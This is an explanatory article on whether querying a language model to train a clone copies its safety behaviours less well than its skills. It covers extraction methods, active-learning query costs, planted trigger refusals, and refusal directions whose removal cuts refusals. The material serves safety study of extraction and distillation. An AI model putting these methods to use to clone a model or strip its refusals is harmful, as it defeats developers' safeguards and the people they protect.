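# Are safety behaviours harder to copy by querying a model than its capabilities?

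## Copying a model by asking it questions

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour is determined by its parameters, which are billions of numbers. Many companies keep the parameters of their best models on their own servers and let customers send questions and receive answers through an interface. Customers can't see the parameters, but anyone who collects enough questions and answers can train a second model to reply in much the same way. Security researchers call this model extraction, while engineers who do it with their own models, or with permission, call it knowledge distillation.

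People who copy a model usually want its skills, such as writing code or solving problems. The model also has safety behaviours: it refuses requests for help with weapons, stops when told to, and has some way of handling situations that nobody foresaw. Ordinary questions draw on the skills constantly but seldom on the safety behaviours, so a copy might pick up the skills long before the safety behaviours. Some AI developers say that copies of their models lack the originals' safeguards. Whether safety behaviours are harder to copy depends on who picks the questions and on what "harder to copy" means.

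### From answers to a second model

In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how the copier writes prompts, sends them to the model and records the replies, then trains another model on these prompt-reply pairs until its replies come close to the recorded ones. The model that answers is the teacher, and the one trained on its answers is the clone, which many papers call the student or the surrogate.

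A copier can train the clone from scratch or adjust an existing model. The starting model matters because it may already refuse dangerous requests or write decent code before it sees any of the teacher's answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared copying methods using a clone that began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. If that clone refuses a request, the refusal may come entirely from the starting model. For its tests of defences, the paper used a clone that began as Qwen2.5-7B, which had not had that training.

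Copiers can learn from the teacher's text or from its probabilities. Sequence distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), needs only the text of the teacher's ordinary replies. The teacher generates complete translations, and the student trains on them as though they were correct.

Logit distillation uses more. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The clone trains to match the whole list at every position. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate the gain with a picture of a cat. The bare label is "cat", but a teacher might give cat 0.72, fox 0.20, dog 0.06 and rabbit 0.02, and a student that sees those numbers learns that this cat looks rather like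 a fox. For text, the quantity that training tries to shrink is

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\big),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the text so far, *p<sub>T</sub>* and *p<sub>S</sub>* are the next-token probabilities of teacher and clone, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of mismatch that equals zero when the two lists are identical. The obstacle is access. As *StatLLaMA* (2026) points out, closed commercial interfaces often do not give out logits, which leaves an outside copier with sequence distillation.

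This difference matters for rare behaviour. Suppose that, on a borderline question, a teacher has a 3% probability of beginning a refusal and a 97% probability of beginning an answer. The recorded text will nearly always be an answer, but the recorded probabilities will always include the 3% chance of refusal. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse whenever a planted trigger appeared in the prompt, and the teachers refused 99% or 100% of triggered prompts. Clones that learned from the teachers' text, with no examples of the planted refusal, refused 0% to 3% of triggered prompts, while clones that learned from probabilities refused up to 85.5%. Knowledge of benchmark questions, which the researchers had put into other teachers, transferred through text as well as through probabilities.

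### Who picks the questions

Query complexity is the number of questions a learner must ask to reach a given accuracy. Theorists had studied it for decades before people worried about chatbots being copied. The relevant field is active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, noted that "parroting" one model with another amounts to active learning with a machine in place of the human labeller. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) formalised this connection in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*.

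The number of labels a learner needs depends on how freely it can choose its inputs. In passive learning, inputs arrive at random from some source, and the learner receives their labels. In pool-based learning, the learner has a large stock of unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled. In query synthesis, the learner can make up any input, including inputs that no real user would send. Query synthesis has worked poorly with human labellers. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a program generated images of handwritten characters, many of which were hybrids that the labellers found meaningless. A deployed model will process even meaningless inputs, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider query synthesis the right description of how a copier works. There is some evidence for this from language models. *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (2021) describes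 work in which random sequences of words, combined with task-specific heuristics, were enough to make approximate copies of systems built on BERT, an early language model.

Their simplest example is a threshold on a line. Every input is a number between 0 and 1, and the teacher answers "no" below some hidden point *w* and "yes" from *w* upwards. The copier wants a clone that disagrees with the teacher on at most a share ε of inputs. With random inputs this takes about 1/ε labels, because the copier needs a labelled point within about ε of *w*, and a random point lands that close only about once in 1/ε tries. A copier who chooses the inputs can ask about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval in which *w* can lie. This takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) questions. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 10 labels instead of 1,000. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample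 complexity bounds for active learning*, gets the same reduction in labels when the learner chooses from a pool of unlabelled points. The learner still draws about 1/ε points, but it sorts them and runs a binary search, so it needs labels only for the few points the search checks.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then fix an error measure, an error limit ε and a budget of *q* queries, and count an attack as successful if, with high probability, it produces a copy within the error limit without exceeding the budget. Under this definition, any query-synthesis learner is also an extraction method that needs the same number of queries, since the copier can run the learner and let the deployed model supply the labels. Simple models can take very few queries. A copier can recover all the parameters of a linear regression with *d* inputs from *d* + 1 well-chosen queries, and the researchers extracted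 most of the flat-boundary classifiers they tried with nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices. The result doesn't show that a language model can be copied with few queries, because the copier would first need a learner that efficient.

Being free to invent inputs helps with some tasks more than others. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that, for straight boundaries in two dimensions, it cuts the number of labels needed to reach error rate ε from the order of 1/ε, for a learner confined to a pool of existing inputs, to the order of log(1/ε). It does not solve the problem of finding a short interval of "yes" somewhere on a line of "no", which is closer to the task of finding a rare refusal. The paper adds that the learner needs some access to the inputs that occur in practice. Without it, a clone could be right on every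 point the copier asked about and wrong on everything that users send. The copier, or whoever judges the copy, therefore has to decide which inputs the copy should be judged on.

### Behaviours that most questions never reach

For the purpose of copying, raw capabilities are skills that show in a large share of ordinary answers, such as grammar, which shows in all of them, and general reasoning, which shows in very many. A conditional behaviour appears only when the input meets some condition. The inputs that meet it form the behaviour's trigger region, and the behaviour's trigger rate, *p*, is the share of ordinary queries that fall in that region.

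Refusals are the clearest example of a safety behaviour. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a later stage of training in which developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests. The usual example, which also appears in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is a user who asks for help making a bomb.

Deference covers accepting correction, stopping when told, following the proper order of instructions, and asking before taking an irreversible step. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, calls this order the "chain of command". Instructions may come from OpenAI, the developer of an application or the user, and when they conflict, the model should follow the higher authority. A clone learns little about any of this from a transcript in which nobody disagrees or interrupts.

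Tail-case judgment is what a model decides in an unusual situation that no simple rule covers. For example, a model told to clear out a company's old files might find a folder that could be the only record of a legal dispute. OpenAI asks its models to fill in missing details in such work while keeping side effects under control, which leaves much to the model's judgment. The trigger region for this behaviour is hard even to describe, because it consists of cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

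Some skills appear only in response to rare queries, while some safety behaviours appear often. Hardly any queries call for translation from a language with few speakers, for example, but a cautious tone in answers about medicines comes up daily. A study that compares how well common skills and rare refusals are copied can therefore easily end up measuring the effect of how often each behaviour appears.

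### Overall and conditional fidelity

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two aims in copying a model. A copier can aim for accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the correct answer, or fidelity, which is how often it gives the teacher's answer, including the teacher's mistakes. Fidelity is more useful for studying refusals and judgment calls, because there is often no agreed correct answer and the question is whether the copy makes the same decisions as the teacher. Measuring fidelity in free text also requires deciding what counts as the same answer. Mansurov and colleagues had another language model judge only whether each reply was a refusal.

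Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, and everything turns on that choice. Overall fidelity is the rate of agreement on ordinary queries. Conditional fidelity is the rate of agreement inside the trigger region. The trigger rate ties them together:

overall fidelity = (1 − *p*) × (fidelity outside the region) + *p* × (conditional fidelity).

Suppose one ordinary query in 10,000 calls for a refusal, and a clone never refuses but matches its teacher on every other query. Its overall fidelity is 99.99%, but its conditional fidelity, measured only on the queries that call for a refusal, is zero.

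Real clones fall far below 99.99% fidelity, which makes the gap harder to see. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had the teacher's full training data and settings and still reached at most 93.4% fidelity, because training is partly random. When a clone already disagrees with its teacher on several queries in a hundred, one more disagreement in 10,000 is too small to notice. Measured by overall fidelity, a clone that agreed on 93.4% of harmless queries and on every refusal would score far below the clone that never refuses. Even a random sample of 1,000 ordinary queries has about a 90% chance of containing none that calls for a refusal. According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, evaluations of distilled models check whether task skills survived but not whether safety characteristics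 did.

A clone that refuses every request has 100% conditional fidelity on the queries the teacher refuses. Evaluations therefore also need to measure how often the clone and teacher agree on harmless queries, especially those that resemble harmful ones.

### What "harder to copy" can mean

A safety behaviour may be harder to copy because it rarely appears. If a model refuses one ordinary query in 10,000, a copier must send about a million to collect 100 refusals, whereas a skill that shows in one answer out of ten yields 100 examples after 1,000 queries. This rarity depends on the copier's queries as well as on the behaviour, because a copier who can write inputs that trigger the behaviour or the skill directly needs only 100 queries for either.

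A safety behaviour can also be harder to copy because its rule is complicated. A teacher may explain how a toxin acts on the body but decline to explain how to make it, and there are many gradations in between. A clone could see plenty of refusals and still put the boundary in the wrong place. Rarity and complexity need not go together. Mansurov and colleagues planted refusals that consisted of a single fixed sentence, triggered by a few characters or words. This behaviour is absent from ordinary text, but its rule is about as simple as a rule can be. By contrast, questions about medicines come up constantly, yet nobody could write down in one line how much caution the answers need.

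The copier may also not want the safety behaviour. Zhao and colleagues distinguish general extraction, which uses broad and varied prompts, from targeted extraction, which aims to copy particular abilities. Someone who wants coding skill has no reason to ask about weapons, and may delete any refusals they collect. The clone will then lack the teacher's refusals even if 50 examples would have been enough to teach them, so their absence doesn't show how many queries it takes to copy them.

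Keeping these meanings apart requires comparing the number of queries needed to reach equal conditional fidelity. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines a successful copy as one that reaches fidelity *t* on a stated set of test inputs within *q* queries. To apply this definition to a particular behaviour, the test set should contain only inputs that call for it. The comparison is then between the number of queries needed to reach, say, 95% fidelity on requests that the teacher refuses and the number needed to reach 95% on programming questions, with the same teacher, the same starting model and the same freedom to choose inputs. If refusals take more queries, and the clone did not reach 95% by refusing harmless requests too, then refusals are harder to copy regardless of what the copier wants to copy. Running the comparison once with ordinary queries and once with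 chosen ones shows how much of the difference arises because ordinary queries rarely include requests that the teacher refuses.

Some behaviours may never reach 95% fidelity by a given method, however many questions the copier asks, so the whole curve of fidelity against queries is more useful than the number of queries needed to get there. Liu and colleagues test four copying methods at several budgets for a similar reason. They train fresh clones on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries and score capability and fidelity separately each time.

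## The cost of finding inputs that trigger a rare behaviour

A clone learns a refusal most directly by training on an example of one, so the copier first has to send a query that the teacher refuses. How many queries that takes depends on where the copier gets them and what it knows about the teacher's rules.

### Waiting for an ordinary query to hit

Suppose a copier sends the teacher ordinary queries, and a share *p* of them fall in the trigger region of some refusal. Each query misses the region with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To push the chance of a complete miss down to δ, the copier needs

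$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

queries, where the approximation holds for small *p*. With δ = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal costs about 3/*p* queries. If one ordinary query in 10,000 calls for a refusal, that is about 30,000 queries. A skill that shows in one answer out of ten takes 29.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but people who filter text have found similar rates. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) describes building classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, pornography and similar content. Depending on the category, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million pages contained such content. These rates are for web pages rather than chatbot queries, so they only suggest a plausible range.

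A teacher may refuse many kinds of request, such as those about explosives or stolen card numbers, and an example of one kind of refusal may teach the clone little about another. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each triggered by 1 query in a million. Together they are still triggered by 1 query in 10,000, so 30,000 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. But those queries would produce only about three refusals on average, covering at most about three of the 100 kinds.

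Seeing every kind takes far more queries. The chance that at least one of the 100 kinds stays unseen is at most 100 × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and reducing this to 0.05 takes about ln(2,000)/*p*, or 7.6 million queries. Most of these queries are needed only to find the last few kinds, since the copier has still missed about 37 kinds after a million queries and about 5 after three million. The full 7.6 million queries produce about 760 refusals, most of them repeats.

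The number of kinds depends partly on the clone. If training the clone on refusals about explosives also makes it refuse requests about poisons, the two count as one kind with a higher trigger rate, and the total falls. The calculation also assumes the teacher refuses every query in the region. If it refuses only half of them, the copier needs twice as many queries.

### Why choosing from a pool may not help

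Binary search finds a threshold on a line with few queries, but Dasgupta gives an example in which choosing queries carefully gains the copier nothing. All the inputs lie on the edge of a circle, and the teacher's rule is a straight line across the plane, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The line can pass through the middle of the circle and divide the inputs in half, or it can cut off only a short arc, so that the teacher answers "yes" everywhere except on that arc.

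The circle can be divided into 1/ε slices that don't overlap, each holding a share ε of the inputs. Suppose the teacher answers "no" on exactly one slice, which is equally likely to be any of them. A "yes" from a point in one slice rules out only that slice, so the learner has to query about half of the slices to have an even chance of finding the hidden one, whatever order it queries them in. With ε = 1 in 10,000, that takes about 5,000 labels.

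Other lines across the same circle are easy to learn, and Dasgupta describes a procedure that shows why. The learner draws a pool of about 1/ε unlabelled points and asks for the labels of randomly chosen points until it has one "yes" and one "no". It then runs a binary search for each of the two places where the answer changes. The random search takes about 1/*i*(*h*) labels, where *h* is the teacher's true rule and *i*(*h*) is the smaller of the shares of "yes" and "no" inputs. The binary searches take about log(1/ε) labels.

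For a rare refusal, *i*(*h*) is the trigger rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000 and the copier wants to locate each edge of the region to within 1 in 100,000, it needs about 10,000 labels on average to find the first refusal and then about 17 for each edge. If the teacher refused half of all inputs, finding the first refusal would take two or three labels, and the edges would take the same number as before. The rule is a straight line in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from rarity. Locating the edge of a less regular safety rule would take more labels, so this example keeps that part of the count artificially low.

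### Counting the places where a behaviour could hide

Dasgupta pictures the hard case as a star, with the rule "yes everywhere" at the centre and an alternative rule at the end of each spoke. Each label rules out at most one alternative. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines the star number of a class of rules as the largest *s* for which there are inputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>s</sub>*, a base rule and *s* alternatives, such that alternative *i* differs from the base rule on *x<sub>i</sub>* and agrees with it on all the other listed inputs.

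Thresholds on a line have a star number of 2, because moving a threshold far enough to change the answer on a distant point also changes it on every point in between. Intervals have an infinite star number, because however many points are listed, an interval can be short enough to contain any one of them and none of the others. If every interval must cover at least a share *w* of the line from 0 to 1, the star number is about 2/*w*, or about 200 for *w* = 0.01.

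Hanneke and Yang prove that, when the labels contain no errors, a learner choosing from a pool needs in the worst case at least on the order of the smaller of *s* and 1/ε labels, and at most on the order of *s* × log(1/ε), where *s* is the star number and ε is the target error rate. The learner therefore needs few extra labels to become more accurate when *s* is small, but when *s* is infinite it may need about as many labels as if it had picked inputs at random.

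Finding a first refusal is easier for a copier than learning the whole rule. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) defines a centred star number for tasks of this sort. It fixes the base rule at "no everywhere", so the number counts how many inputs could each be the only "yes". The centred star number is never larger than the ordinary star number.

These results apply to pool-based learning. When a copier makes up its own inputs, the star number no longer determines how many queries it needs. Straight boundaries in the plane have an infinite star number, but Wang and Dughmi found that a learner that makes up its inputs can learn them with few queries. Dasgupta's circle example is hard only because the learner must choose points on the circle. A line that cuts a thin slice off the circle continues beyond it, so the learner could locate the line from the labels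 of points well outside the circle.

An interval on a line offers no such help, because every input outside it gets the same "no", wherever the interval lies. Wang and Dughmi connect the two cases by placing the points of the interval problem along a curve in the plane, where a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. The two problems are equally hard if the learner can ask only about those points, but only the interval problem stays hard once it can ask about points off the curve. Those extra points help because a single answer can rule out many possible locations at once.

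Dasgupta's third example shows how much a few such inputs can reduce the number of labels a learner needs, even if the learner has to find those inputs in a pool. The circle now sits at height one in three-dimensional space, and the rule is a flat plane through the origin. A tiny share τ of inputs comes from a second circle at height zero. A plane that cuts only a sliver off the upper circle still cuts the lower circle exactly in half. The learner runs a binary search on the lower circle, uses the result to pick out a "yes" and a "no" on the upper one, and then runs a binary search there. This takes about log(1/ε) labels, but the pool must hold about 1/τ unlabelled inputs to include enough of the helpful ones.

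A copier who can write their own inputs doesn't have to wait for ones that trigger a rare behaviour. It might help to ask a language model which requests it declines. Few users ask this, and an accurate answer would cover many kinds of refusal at once. An incomplete or inaccurate answer would lead the copier to test the wrong requests.

### A secret password and a public subject

If a behaviour is triggered by one of *N* possible inputs and each query can check only one, a copier who invents queries needs about *N*/2 on average. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) works out the worst case for a hidden string of *n* binary digits, where the learner may ask of any string whether it is the hidden one. In that case, an opponent answers "no" every time and chooses the hidden string only when one candidate remains. Each "no" eliminates one string, so the learner needs 2<sup>*n*</sup>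 − 1 questions. This number doesn't depend on how often the hidden string appears in ordinary queries.

A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values. A copier trying to find a behaviour that only this password triggers would need about 104 billion guesses on average. A copier looking for a refusal to explain how to make a bomb already knows the subject and can ask about it in the first query.

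Suppose that one ordinary query in a million contains the password and another one in a million asks about bombs. A copier who sends real users' queries needs about three million of them for a 95% chance of triggering a given behaviour. A copier who writes its own queries can trigger the bomb refusal almost immediately, but guessing the password takes tens of thousands of times as many queries as finding it among those of real users. A low trigger rate therefore can't be used to predict whether a copier who writes its own queries will find the behaviour.

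Angluin similarly compares guessing with random sampling. If the learner receives random labelled strings and needs only to be approximately right, the number of strings it needs grows in proportion to *n* rather than exponentially. The sample will probably include any string common enough to matter, and getting a very rare string wrong reduces accuracy only slightly. Overall fidelity also requires only approximate correctness, so a clone could achieve it without ever finding the password.

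The refusals that Mansurov and colleagues planted in their teachers resemble the password, since a few characters or words trigger them. Most real refusals can't work this way. A developer who wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb needs it to refuse however the request is phrased, so the trigger has to be a subject that users can recognise and name.

Copiers will often have partial knowledge of the subject. They may have a rough sense of which requests sound dangerous without knowing where the teacher refuses. Dughmi and colleagues study a comparable problem, in which a program generates candidate answers, gives each a score that takes little effort to compute, and runs more demanding checks until a candidate passes. If the scores can be unrelated to the checks, every search method will in some cases need far more effort than a searcher who knows which candidates are likely to pass.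 The extra effort grows with the centred star number, up to a limit set by the ratio of the effort of checking a candidate to the effort of generating one.

If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, the searcher can do much better. The researchers give a method that generates candidates in growing batches and checks the highest-scoring ones first, and they prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the informed searcher. In tests on 27 mathematics problems and 83 programming problems that the underlying models could solve at least occasionally, it always found a correct answer. Its average cost was 2.9 times lower on the mathematics problems and 5.5 times lower on the programming problems than that of the lowest-cost fixed plan that also always succeeded. The experiments looked for correct answers rather than refusals, but the theory covers any search where getting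 a hint takes little effort and checking takes a lot. For a copier, the hint could be how dangerous a request sounds, and the check could be a query to the teacher.

### What one known example saves

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, point out that learning an interval takes on the order of 1/ε labels from scratch but only about log(1/ε) if the learner starts with one input inside it, because it can then search outwards for each end. They argue that people often have such inputs. For example, someone building a hate-speech filter can find plenty of hate speech with a web search, while a random batch of text would probably contain none.

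They model this help as a second source of information, called SEARCH, which the learner can use alongside ordinary labels. Given all the rules that are still possible, SEARCH returns an input that every one of them gets wrong, or reports that no such input exists. When the "yes" region consists of *k* separate intervals and the target error rate is ε, their method needs at most *k* + log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) searches and a number of labels polynomial in *k* and log(1/ε). For 100 intervals and an error rate of one in a million, that is at most 120 searches. An example from one interval doesn't reveal where the others are, so each kind of refusal still needs its own example.

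The report that no counterexample exists is the weak point. A person searching the web can find another counterexample but can't guarantee that none remain. Proving that a copy has missed no rare region is a separate problem.

Attenberg and Provost compared searching for examples with choosing examples to label, using six text collections in which between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 200 documents belonged to the wanted (positive) class. Uncertainty sampling, a common active-learning method, selects the documents that the current classifier is least certain about for labelling. A classifier trained on almost no positive documents is poor at locating more, and the method kept choosing negative ones. Supplying equal numbers of positive and negative documents improved accuracy much faster. They concluded that the main difficulty was finding examples of the rare class at all, rather than finding examples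 close to the decision boundary.

The experiment simulated a search by drawing at random from documents already labelled positive, instead of having people look for them. A real searcher would tend to find the obvious cases first, so the results are better evidence of how useful a representative set of examples is than of how well people can assemble one.

Suppose instead that the copier has a list of topics, writes prompts for each of the 100 kinds of refusal, and triggers the refusal with half of them. After *m* prompts for a given kind, the chance of having missed it is (1/2)<sup>*m*</sup>. The chance of having missed at least one kind is therefore at most 100 × (1/2)<sup>*m*</sup>, which falls below 0.05 at *m* = 11, or 1,100 prompts in all. The table gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of each result, under the same assumed rates.

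| What the copier wants to see | Ordinary queries | Prompts written from a topic list |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal of any kind | 30,000 | 5 |
| One refusal of a particular kind | 3 million | 5 |
| One refusal of every kind | 7.6 million | 1,100 |

A copier who moves to the next topic after the first refusal would need only about two prompts per topic on average, or 200 in all. Even if only one in ten prompts triggered a refusal, 7,300 would be enough.

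The number of queries the list saves depends heavily on whether it is complete. Suppose it covers 90 of the 100 kinds. The copier finds those 90 with about a thousand prompts, but more prompts on the listed topics will never reveal the other 10. If it uses ordinary queries to find them, it needs about 5.3 million, which is 70% of what it would have needed without a list. Attenberg and Provost encountered a milder form of this problem with keyword filters. Selecting pages that contained certain phrases made the wanted class much less rare, but it also biased the collection towards the kinds of objectionable page that used those phrases.

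### Whether knowing the right inputs is free

A count of 1,100 queries does not include whatever it took to obtain the list. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on model copying routinely leaves this out. Many published attacks seem to take little effort because the copier starts with inputs like those the teacher learned from. In experiments on image classifiers and a language classifier, the paper measured the value of such inputs separately from that of a clever method for choosing queries, and found that having the right inputs mattered more.

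One of the researchers' teacher models sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes with 95.5% accuracy. A copier who had a random tenth of the teacher's training images, and labelled them with the teacher, built a clone that was 79.2% accurate. With half of the images, the clone reached 92.1%. A copier with no suitable images could use a method that generates artificial ones, but this took 20 million queries. The researchers estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of being useful for CIFAR-10 and a 0.01% chance for the language task. At those rates, a copier would need about 30 million random images or 30,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one useful input.

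They also tested why unsuitable inputs sometimes help. They altered the teachers to give plausible but wrong answers to unfamiliar-looking inputs, and left the answers to familiar ones unchanged. Copiers who had relied on unfamiliar inputs mostly lost their advantage, and some did worse than if they had used only their own suitable inputs. The effect was weaker for some of the text queries, which resembled the teacher's real data more closely. Unsuitable inputs help only to the extent that the teacher's behaviour on them reflects its behaviour on suitable ones. For copying safety behaviour, a large number of harmless questions may therefore not replace a few that call for a refusal.

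The choice of method also depends on prices. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all of CIFAR-10 costs about $2,400. Copying with 20 million queries would therefore save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012, whereas copying with 3,000 well-chosen images would save money at up to $0.80 a query. The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Assuming a query costs $0.001, 7.6 million ordinary queries cost $7,600, while the 1,100 prompts from the topic list cost $1.10 plus the cost of writing them. The list is cheaper as long as each prompt costs less than about $6.90 to write. Attenberg and Provost likewise treat the price of a search relative to the price of a label as the deciding factor. Where neither approach was clearly better, a mixture of the two could beat both.

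A comparison of how hard safety behaviours and capabilities are to copy should treat the copier's prior knowledge the same way in both cases. Someone copying programming skill already knows what a programming question looks like, so they don't send random text until one appears. If the comparison leaves out the work of acquiring that knowledge, it should also leave out the work of learning that chatbots refuse to help with bombs. Counting only the second would make safety behaviours look harder to copy than they are. But if the copier can get some knowledge only from the teacher, the queries needed to get it should be counted.

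Shafran and colleagues found that clones trained on the correct labels did about as well as clones trained on the teacher's answers, so the teacher had served mainly as a replaceable source of labels. Similarly, a copier with a list of requests that plainly call for a refusal already knows the right answer to each, and could write the refusals without querying the teacher. The teacher's answers are more useful on borderline requests, where the copier can't predict the decision.

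### Which triggers are public

OpenAI publishes much of what a copier would need to reproduce ordinary refusals. Its Model Spec contains hard rules that users and application developers cannot override. OpenAI describes these as mostly prohibitions, covering catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law. The document also has additional rules for users under 18, and OpenAI wants it to list every major category of behaviour that matters for evaluation. It includes sample prompts, many of them close to a decision boundary, and OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as many of its statements as the company could with a small number of examples. Anyone can find the subjects of the main refusals in these documents, so the rarity of those refusals in ordinary traffic makes them only slightly harder to copy. Where a developer publishes nothing, a copier could still guess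 the obvious subjects, though its list would probably have more gaps.

The triggers for deference are public as well. Besides the chain of command, the Model Spec contains guidance on side effects, under which the model should avoid irreversible actions where it can, keep its actions in proportion to the task and spare people bad surprises. A copier therefore knows to create situations in which instructions clash, someone tells the model to stop or a task includes an irreversible step. Finding this behaviour may take few queries, but each one takes more work to prepare than a sentence about a forbidden subject. To see whether a model asks before deleting something, for example, the copier has to give it a task, some tools and something to delete.

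OpenAI says that the Model Spec does not record every internal policy distinction, so a model may treat two requests on the same published subject differently for a reason that outsiders can't look up. A copier can start from the published subject and vary the details. That leaves far fewer possibilities to search than a password does, but the number of queries needed depends on how finely the teacher divides the subject.

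Tail-case judgment has no list of triggers, public or private. OpenAI writes that real use contains unusual contexts and edge cases that appear only at scale, and that no training process can cover them all. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. Even the developer may not know about such a behaviour until a user runs into it. A copier has to rely on ordinary queries or its own imagination, without knowing the trigger rate or how many kinds of case exist. For example, it could easily set up a task in which a model clears out a company's old files, but it would have to think of including the only record of a legal dispute to learn what the teacher does with it.

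## The cost of learning where a safety behaviour begins and ends

A clone trained on a hundred refused requests can learn what a refusal looks like, but not which milder versions of those requests the teacher would have answered. The copier needs extra queries to learn that, and the number depends on how complex the rule is. Plain refusals may follow one boundary between harmless and dangerous requests. Tail-case judgments may be a long list of separate decisions, and deference depends on what happened earlier in a conversation or task.

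### A single boundary

Suppose requests about a toxin run along a scale from harmless to dangerous, and the teacher starts refusing at one point. A copier that has one answered request and one refused request can use binary search to find that point to within 1% of the scale in about seven queries.

Real requests vary in several ways, such as how much detail they ask for and what purpose they give. If ten such features matter and each can vary smoothly, ten points on a flat boundary are enough to locate it. The copier can find each point with a binary search between an answered request and a refused one. Each search takes about seven queries, so the copier needs about 70 in total. Nobody can adjust the wording of a request this smoothly, and errors in the ten points add up. Still, the number of queries grows with the number of features that matter, which is far smaller than the number of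 possible requests.

Research on the internal workings of language models gives some reason to think that refusals are simple. As a model processes text, its internal activity at each token is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded this activity in 13 open chat models as the models read harmful and harmless instructions. They subtracted the average activity on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a direction in that space. When they added this direction to a model's activity, the model refused harmless requests too. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

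The finding suggests that a clone may have little to learn if its starting model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because it then only has to learn to refuse the harmful ones. It doesn't prove that the rule for refusing is simple, since a single direction can control refusal even if the computation that activates it is complicated. The direction is also inside the teacher, where a copier who only sends queries can't see it.

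*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two later corrections to this account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each produce refusals. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

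In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of prompt, including requests for help with crime, requests for things the model can't do, and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together.

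The control these directions share therefore seems to set how readily a model refuses, rather than how it distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. If training on a few refusals mainly turns up this control, a clone will soon refuse dangerous requests, but also many harmless ones.

Some categories of refusal also have more in common than others. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. A clone trained on examples of refused crime requests may therefore learn a lot about refusing hate speech but much less about handling requests that leave out something important.

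### How few examples install a refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, started with four models that had no training in following instructions, so any refusals had to come from the new examples. They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe replies, which came in several versions. They then tested it on harmful requests and on look-alikes, harmless requests that share wording with harmful ones, such as asking how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one harmful test set and one set of look-alikes.

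| Content of the 256 safe replies | Harmful requests answered | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and a reason | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4% | 80% |

With 256 training examples of any version, the model learned to refuse nearly every plainly harmful request, but results on the look-alikes varied much more between versions. Kim and Kim argue that stock refusal sentences lead a model to react to alarming words instead of to what the user wants. Most of the replies in the public dataset they used had originally combined a stock sentence with a reason, and that combination did worst on the look-alikes. If a teacher refuses in the same style, training a clone on its unedited refusals may make the clone refuse far too much.

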